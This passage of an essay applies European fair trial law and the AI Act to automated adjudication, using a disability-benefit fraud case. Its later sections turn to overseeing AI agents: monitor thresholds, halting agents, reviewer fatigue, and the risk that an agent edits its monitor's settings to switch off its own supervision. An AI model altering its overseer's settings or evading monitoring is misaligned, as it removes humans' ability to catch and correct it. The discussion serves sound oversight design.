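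Suppose a worker who is owed wages can have a model's decision today or a judge's in five years. Leaving her unpaid for that long shows no respect for her dignity, and would probably breach the right to a hearing within a reasonable time. The state could let the model order payment now and let the employer appeal to a judge later. That seems better than either option alone, though the employer might never recover the money if the judge reversed the order.

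However, the state may have caused the delay by hiring too few judges. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for arrangements in which well-off people still deal with humans while everyone else gets an automated substitute. If companies got a judge within a month and workers got a model, the workers would have a legitimate complaint even if every decision was correct, because the state would be treating them as less important. A shortage of judges is also a weak justification for letting machines convict people. A man in prison awaiting trial could welcome a model's order to release him and still reasonably object to being convicted by it.

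Some litigants would choose the model even if a fair human judge could hear their case tomorrow. If the human judge exists to protect the litigant's own dignity, it is natural to let her give up that protection, though the law may refuse. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a mayor's ban on a dwarf-throwing show on the ground of human dignity, although the man being thrown wanted to keep his job. The arguments from blame, self-rule and public authority concern what a community owes all its members, which one litigant can't waive. This helps explain why two companies may choose an AI arbitrator for a contract dispute, while a defendant should perhaps not be able to choose an AI jury.

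Hardly anyone thinks a person must deliberate over a €30 parking fine, and requiring one to do so in every case would rule out automated fines that drivers can challenge in court. Satterthwaite is right that a small sum can matter a great deal to a poor person, but that is a reason to make challenges free and simple. Lazar's concern still applies, because decisions that are trivial individually can give great power to whoever controls all of them. A city that quietly instructed its model to interpret every ambiguous sign against drivers could take millions of euros from them.

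### Where each argument requires a human

| Argument | Can a litigant waive it? | Does it apply to a parking fine? | Where it requires a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | Does not arise | Only if people decide better | Wherever people decide better |
| Dignity | Usually | Barely | Convictions, detention and other judgments of a person's conduct |
| Someone to blame | No | Only for whoever runs the system | Convictions and detention; elsewhere, in charge of the system |
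| Role reversal | No | Only in its strict form | Every case in its strict form; otherwise juries and pardons |
| Public authority | No | Yes | Control of the institution |
| Contested values | No | Rarely | Cases that change or extend the law |

Only the strictest versions of the dignity and role-reversal arguments require a human in every case, and they are hard to defend. If only a person can treat another person with respect, then even speed cameras violate drivers' dignity. Requiring judges to be exposed to the consequences of their own rulings would disqualify most immigration judges, who don't face deportation themselves. The more moderate versions are more plausible, but they would allow a model to make many civil and administrative decisions.

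Human control of the institution is the hardest requirement to avoid, because it applies however accurate the model is and however little is at stake. Having a human merely sign the model's decisions does not meet it. Such a review may reassure people, as Chen and colleagues found, but it gives citizens no power over the model.

The tenant has therefore lost little if she is plainly behind on her rent, elected representatives openly adopted the model and can withdraw it, and she could have had a judge if her case had raised a new question. If a private company controlled the model, she would have a serious complaint even though the judgment was the same. A man the model convicted of burglary would have a complaint whoever controlled the model, because no fellow citizen had taken responsibility for condemning him.

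## Which oversight functions need a human

A court case involves sorting the file, testing the evidence, reaching a decision and writing the reasons, and a model could do some of this work without any loss to the person concerned. The judgments on Article 6 suggest a rough test for which steps a human should keep. No court has stated this test. It is an inference from rulings about human officials, and the European Court of Human Rights might reject it when it hears a case about a model.

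### A test inferred from the case law

The case for having a human decide is strongest when a step is final, determines someone's rights or blames them, depends on credibility or contested values, and cannot be fully reheard by a person.

Whether an oversight function needs a human depends mostly on whether it decides someone's rights or blame, because Article 6 doesn't apply otherwise. It didn't apply to the fact-finders in *Fayed*, for example. The requirement is stricter for criminal charges. Under *De Cubber*, a fair appeal can't excuse an unfair trial, so if a model is not a tribunal, a person has to try the case from the start.

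For many other decisions, *Öztürk* and similar cases allow an official to decide first, provided a court with full jurisdiction can rehear the matter. But a refusal that a court could overturn is still final for a claimant who misses the deadline, so finality has to be considered separately from whether a rehearing is available.

The argument for having humans judge credibility comes from *Tsfayo* and the Ramos case, which both depended on whether someone was telling the truth. The case law gives less support for having humans settle contested values. The main reason to require it is the philosophical principle that whoever settles a disputed value for everybody should answer to the public for it.

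A model can therefore take any step that neither determines rights nor assigns blame, provided that a person makes the actual decision afterwards. It can also make the first decision about someone's rights if a person can rehear the whole case and the losing party can realistically get that rehearing. This is riskier when the decision depends on credibility or contested values. Criminal convictions require a human decision-maker throughout.

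The test covers only steps that go against someone. If a model wrongly drops a fraud inquiry, the public loses money, but the suspect has no complaint. An agency could therefore let a model close cases by itself and require a person only for adverse decisions. A court hearing a landlord-tenant dispute doesn't have this option, because every judgment goes against one of the parties.

Satterthwaite would find the test too lenient, because she wants a human to make every final judicial decision, however small the claim. Someone who cares only about decision quality would find it too strict. The inference also has a gap, because a later rehearing can cure an official's lack of independence, but the European Court of Human Rights has never had to decide whether it can also cure the absence of any human at the first stage.

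### A disability benefit stopped for suspected fraud

Suppose a man receives €900 a month in disability benefits because a spinal injury keeps him from working. A model that compares benefit claims with bank records detects that a building firm has been paying him €400 a month since the spring. The agency suspects he works there. He says his brother owns the firm and is repaying a loan.

| Stage | Does it need a human? | Ground |
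|---|---|---|
| Flagging the claim | No | It settles nothing, if someone then investigates |
| Summarising the file | No, if the person who decides also reads the important documents | A summary can leave out or prejudge the disputed fact |
| Suspending payment provisionally | Not to start it in an urgent case, but a person must review it within days | It is short and reversible |
| Deciding to stop the benefit | Yes in this case | It turns on his honesty, and most people don't appeal |
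| Drafting the reasons | No, if the person who decided supplies and checks them | The reasons must be the decider's own |
| Hearing the appeal | Yes | It may be his last chance of a full rehearing |
| Imposing a penalty for fraud | Yes | It blames him |
| Changing the rules or the model | Yes | It settles contested values for everyone, and an individual appeal rarely reaches it |

No human staff could compare every claim with every bank account, so flagging is an obvious task for a model. The man should still learn that a model flagged him. Under equality of arms (each side's right to present its case without a disadvantage), the Council of Europe concludes that a party should know what role an AI system played, what criteria it uses and how it might affect the result. The agency could also mix randomly chosen claims into the investigators' files without marking them, so that investigators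 have less reason to treat every file as a probable fraud.

The summary is riskier than it looks. Writing "he received wages from a building firm" instead of "he received €400 a month from a building firm" already classifies the payments as wages, which leaves little to decide for an official who reads only the summary.

The law might allow a model to stop the benefit if national legislation authorised this and a court could rehear the whole case. The table is stricter than the law here because honesty is at issue. An official can phone the brother, ask to see the loan agreement and hear the man's explanation before his income stops. If the agency had stopped the benefit because he had reached pension age, a model could have made the decision, since his date of birth is easy to check and nobody's honesty would be in question. Because the answer depends on the dispute as well as the stage,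 an agency would need a way to move a case to an official once the claimant contested the facts.

Deputat distinguishes four levels of human involvement in civil courts. At the lowest level of automation, AI does only administrative work. With a "human in the loop", it helps analyse the case and draft parts of the decision. With a "human on the loop", it analyses the whole file and drafts a decision for a judge to approve. With a "human out of the loop", it decides alone. The benefit case needs several of these levels at once. A law that prescribed a single level for "benefit decisions" would either waste officials' time on scanning bank records or give them too little control over findings of fraud.

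On appeal, the agency's model could organize the documents and list the disputed points, but a judge should hear the man. The model that flagged him should not assess its own output.

A penalty goes further than stopping the benefit, because it implies that he lied to get the money, not just that he wasn't entitled to it. The Council of Europe warns that a biased algorithm can make the outcome of someone's case depend on how a group behaved in the past, which may interfere with the presumption of innocence. A fraud score of 92% describes people with similar bank records and can't by itself prove that this man deceived anyone. A state could probably automate a small fixed charge for a late form, much like a parking fine, but a finding of fraud condemns him as dishonest and could lose him a job years later.

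Changing the model's settings affects more people than any of the other steps. Suppose the agency investigates the 5,000 people who score above 80, of whom 1,000 are honest. Lowering the threshold to 60 would add 4,000 people who are committing fraud and 6,000 who are honest. An official who answers to a minister or parliament should decide whether catching the 4,000 justifies investigating the 6,000, because that isn't a technical question, and should publish the decision.

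### Why a provisional suspension can come first

A provisional measure keeps the final decision from becoming pointless, for example by freezing a bank account before someone empties it. In *Micallef v. Malta*, which began with an injunction against a neighbour, the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 6 can apply to interim measures. It accepted that in exceptional cases, such as those that depend on a very quick decision, a court may not be able to meet every requirement immediately, but it insisted that the judge must be independent and impartial even then.

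*Micallef* supports the idea that urgency can justify postponing a hearing but not skipping it, though the case concerned courts and so doesn't directly authorize an agency's model to suspend payments. By the same reasoning, a model may act first when delay would cause serious harm, the measure is reversible, and a person reviews it promptly without waiting for a complaint. The model then decides only what happens in the few days before that review.

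The length of the suspension matters a great deal. If the agency suspends 1,000 people like the man with the spinal injury, and 400 of them are honest, a week's suspension withholds about €83,000 in total from those 400. A three-month suspension withholds €1.08 million, and by then some of them will have missed enough rent to lose their homes, which paying them back later won't undo.

For the same reason, the suspension should lapse automatically unless a person confirms it. Otherwise, a backlog of reviews would make a provisional suspension permanent. With automatic lapse, a backlog costs the agency money, which gives it a reason to hire more reviewers.

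The man's case is not very urgent by this standard. If the agency pays him for another week and he turns out to be working, it has lost about €208 and can try to recover it. If it suspends his payments in the meantime, he may have no savings to live on. *Recital 58* of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, states that people on benefits typically depend on them and are "in a vulnerable position" towards the authorities. Automatic suspension would be better used when someone changes a claimant's bank details and immediately requests €20,000 in arrears. A model that held that payment for a day might protect the claimant from a thief.

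### How the EU AI Act divides the same tasks

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III. Two of these uses bear on the benefit case. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and whether to reduce or revoke those benefits. Point 8(a) covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case.

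A provider can't escape these rules just by promising human involvement. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the system's purpose, which human involvement does not change. The Act does exempt systems that pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks and improvements to work a person has already finished. It never applies to a system that profiles people, as a fraud detector may well do.

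According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a note by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the Commission presented the guidelines on 19 May 2026 without a formal timetable for adoption, and they will not bind anyone even when final. But the guidelines' examples are more detailed than anything in the Act.

The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a list of examples about benefits, classifies a tool that flags applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even though a case handler then takes over. The flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay or suspension, so flagging shouldn't be treated as harmless. The example is still consistent with the verdict in the table, because the Act regulates how a high-risk tool is built and overseen but doesn't require a person to do the flagging.

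A tool that summarises medical reports is exempt if it does nothing else and the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The European Commission also exempts a chatbot that tells a handler the applicant's age, but classes one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility as high-risk. Both distinctions fit the test well, because they depend on how much of the decision the handler still has to make.

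The European Commission's treatment of loan complaints fits the inferred test less well. The Commission places systems that handle complaints about a credit decision outside the high-risk category, as long as they don't assess creditworthiness again. Under the test, a complaint deserves more human attention than the original refusal, since it may be the customer's last realistic chance to correct a mistake.

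For courts, the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes any system that analyses a case and drafts the judgment as high-risk, including for small claims and payment orders for undisputed debts. A tool that sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance, is exempt unless it also makes recommendations on admissibility that go beyond technical checks. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts missing from the draft is also exempt, unless it assesses credibility or suggests what happened. This second exemption is sensible because the judge forms a view before seeing the tool's output.

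One of the European Commission's examples is doubtful. The Commission puts a tool that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence outside point 8(a) because, it says, the tool organises material without evaluating it. But in a dispute about who knew what and when, choosing which events to include in the timeline could decide the case.

An agency might try to avoid the rules by buying separate tools for flagging, summarising and recommending, and calling each one "preparatory". The European Commission would assess such tools together if their combined output materially influences a decision, and would treat AI agents that carry out linked actions the same way. The inferred test needs the same rule, because a person who receives a flagged file, a biased summary and a recommendation has much less freedom to decide than someone who receives only one of them.

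The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. It does not generally require them to consider every case. It does require this for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and migration. Article 14 has no equivalent rule for benefits or courts, so it does not turn recital 61's statement that final judicial decisions must remain "human-driven" into a requirement.

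*The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* points out that the Act also does not directly address several problems that scholars of public administration had identified, including how to give reasons for an opaque system's decisions and when a human must review a decision before it reaches a court. These questions concern what the agency owes the man with the spinal injury. The Act offers little on them because its approach comes largely from product safety law, which mainly covers whether a tool is fit to sell and use.

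The high-risk duties for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. Systems already in use by the new date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits agency that installed a fraud detector in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied, although fair trial law and the GDPR would apply throughout.

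### Overseeing AI systems

Companies increasingly use AI models to monitor other models, particularly *agents*, which carry out tasks such as writing and running software with little supervision. Fair trial law does not apply to the monitored agent, because it has no civil rights for a tribunal to determine and stopping it is not a punishment. Some people take seriously the possibility that AI systems have interests that matter morally, but such interests would not make an agent a party under Article 6.

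Suspending a user is the oversight function closest to fair trial law, because a person loses access to a service. Suppose a model suspends a freelance programmer for writing malicious software, when she was testing a client's security with the client's permission. Article 6 still doesn't bind the company, and the EU rule against fully automated complaint decisions on online platforms may not cover every AI provider. The inferred test would let the model suspend her at once, as long as a person reviews the case within a day or two. A person should also make any decision to ban her permanently or report her to the police, since both treat her as a wrongdoer.

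For the other functions, fair trial law is only an analogy. Some of its reasons carry over and others don't.

Monitoring resembles flagging. A model can read every line of an agent's activity log, which no human team could do, and flag anything suspicious. But a false flag harms a benefit claimant, whereas one against an agent usually wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. A failure to flag an agent may be far more serious, and nobody will appeal against it. People should therefore examine a sample of the activity that the monitor passed as safe.

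Halting an agent resembles the provisional suspension, but the case for automating it is stronger because an agent can delete a database in seconds and doesn't need an income while it waits. A criminal defendant gets the benefit of the doubt because punishing the innocent is a grave wrong. That reason does not apply to an agent, so doubt should normally favour stopping it.

Exceptions arise when other people depend on the agent's work. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's appointment records could leave patients without appointments. The stop button in Article 14 must bring a system to a halt "in a safe state", which is a useful standard for agents too. Restarting an agent deserves more human attention than stopping it, because restarting exposes people to the risk again.

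People need to approve the release of a new model, for reasons that have little to do with trials. Models can run the safety tests and summarise the results, but somebody then has to decide how much risk to impose on the public in return for the benefits, which is a contested question of value. The decision may also be irreversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded. The people a bad release would harm get no hearing, and fair trial law doesn't entitle them to one, so it is more important that the people who approve the release can be named, questioned and dismissed.

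The case for human control is strongest for changes to the overseer itself. Editing the monitoring model's instructions, raising its threshold or replacing it with a new version can alter every later decision to flag or halt. An agent able to make these changes could switch off its own supervision, which would breach the rule against judging one's own cause in spirit if not in law. A company could borrow the AI Act's rule for biometric matches and require two people to check each change separately. It should also keep the monitor's settings where no agent can write to them, because a written rule alone would not stop a capable agent from changing them.

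### A reason that weakens as models improve

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, justifies human oversight differently. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which describes how it wants Claude to behave and which it uses in training. The constitution gives high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, generally placing this above Claude's other ethical values. The reason is that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without being aware of it, and people need to be able to notice and correct them.

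They support the priority by comparing four cases. If a model has good values and accepts correction, little is lost. If it has bad values but accepts correction, people can avert a disaster. If it has good values but resists correction, things may turn out well, but only by luck. If it has bad values and resists correction, the result could be catastrophic. Accepting correction therefore sacrifices little and may prevent great harm.

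Oversight is worth having if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, where *p* is the probability that the model's values are seriously flawed, *L* is the harm that oversight would then prevent, and *c* is the loss it causes when the values are good. Suppose, using invented figures, that *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 1. If *p* is 5%, oversight prevents an expected harm of 50 and causes an expected loss of 0.95. If *p* is 0.05%, it prevents an expected harm of 0.5 and causes an expected loss of almost 1, so it is no longer worth having. This reason for oversight therefore weakens as models become more reliable.

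The case for oversight may weaken slowly. If *L* is a global catastrophe, even a tiny *p* justifies a good deal of oversight. People also have to use their own estimate of *p*, which won't fall without evidence that the model has improved. Askell and colleagues stress that humans can't yet verify whether a model's values and abilities are good enough to trust its judgment. They expect to extend autonomy step by step as tools improve and the track record grows.

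Fair trial law has reasons of both kinds. Some are about accuracy, such as the worry that a model will misjudge whether the man's brother really borrowed money. That worry should fade if models prove good at such questions, and the agency could then reasonably let a model make the first decision in his case too. But if condemning him for fraud requires a fellow citizen, greater accuracy would not remove the objection to a model doing it. It also would not give a model the authority to decide how many honest people the agency may investigate to catch one cheat.

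The contrast with the constitution isn't complete, because Askell and colleagues also care about legitimacy. If thieves stole the model, or a group inside Anthropic bypassed the company's official processes, Claude would no longer be expected to support their attempts to control it. The document lists a group of people, possibly including Anthropic's staff, using AI to seize power illegitimately as one of the worst outcomes. These concerns would remain even if models became perfectly reliable, and would perhaps grow, since a perfectly obedient model is more useful to people trying to seize power.

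But legitimacy in the constitution mostly concerns who may give the model instructions, and people the model harms have no part in it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, makes this criticism in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. It finds that the constitution has "little to say" about how others could hold Anthropic to account, and warns that good intentions may leave users with nothing if they have no recourse. The programmer with the suspended account could fairly make the same complaint, because oversight that protects the public from a flawed model does not by itself give her anyone to appeal to.

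### Speed, volume and scarce attention

People are slow in all of these roles, and an agent may take thousands of actions before a reviewer has opened the first log. That is a good reason to automate the stop, but not the decision that follows, because the danger has passed once the agent has halted. The Council of Europe also applies to AI the European Court of Human Rights' rule that courts may not disregard a party's right to see and answer the other side's case merely to save time.

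Volume is a more serious problem, but dividing the work by function makes it manageable. Suppose an agency pays benefits to a million people. If officials spent half an hour a year on each file, the agency would need more than 300 full-time staff for that task alone. If a model flagged 2% of the files and officials spent half an hour on each of those, the agency would need about six. Interviews in some cases would require more staff, but still far fewer than 300.

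The same calculation for AI agents depends heavily on how often the monitor flags an action. If agents take ten million actions a day and the monitor flags one in 10,000, people would have 1,000 flags to check. At five minutes each, that is about 83 hours of work, or eleven reviewers. If the monitor flagged one in 100, the company would need more than a thousand reviewers. It would be tempted to raise the threshold until its existing staff could check every flag, which would mean basing the amount of danger it tolerates on its hiring budget. Senior people should set this threshold openly, as they should the agency's fraud threshold.

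Hiring enough reviewers doesn't guarantee that they pay attention. Someone who checks 90 flags a day and finds that 89 are harmless will soon expect the ninetieth to be harmless too, and approve it without really checking. A second model could remove the obvious false alarms first, leaving people with fewer and harder cases. But this would also hide some cases from them, and the two models may miss the same problems, so reviewers should also see a few of the discarded cases.

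Huq would add that people can make a good model's decisions worse. If an agency's records showed that officials who overruled the model were usually wrong, officials should stop overruling it on questions where it has all the relevant information. They could better spend that time calling people like the man with the spinal injury, whose loan agreement is in a drawer and not in any database. Such evidence could justify having a model make a first decision instead of a person. It would not affect who should impose the penalty, because the case for having a person do that never depended on people making fewer mistakes.
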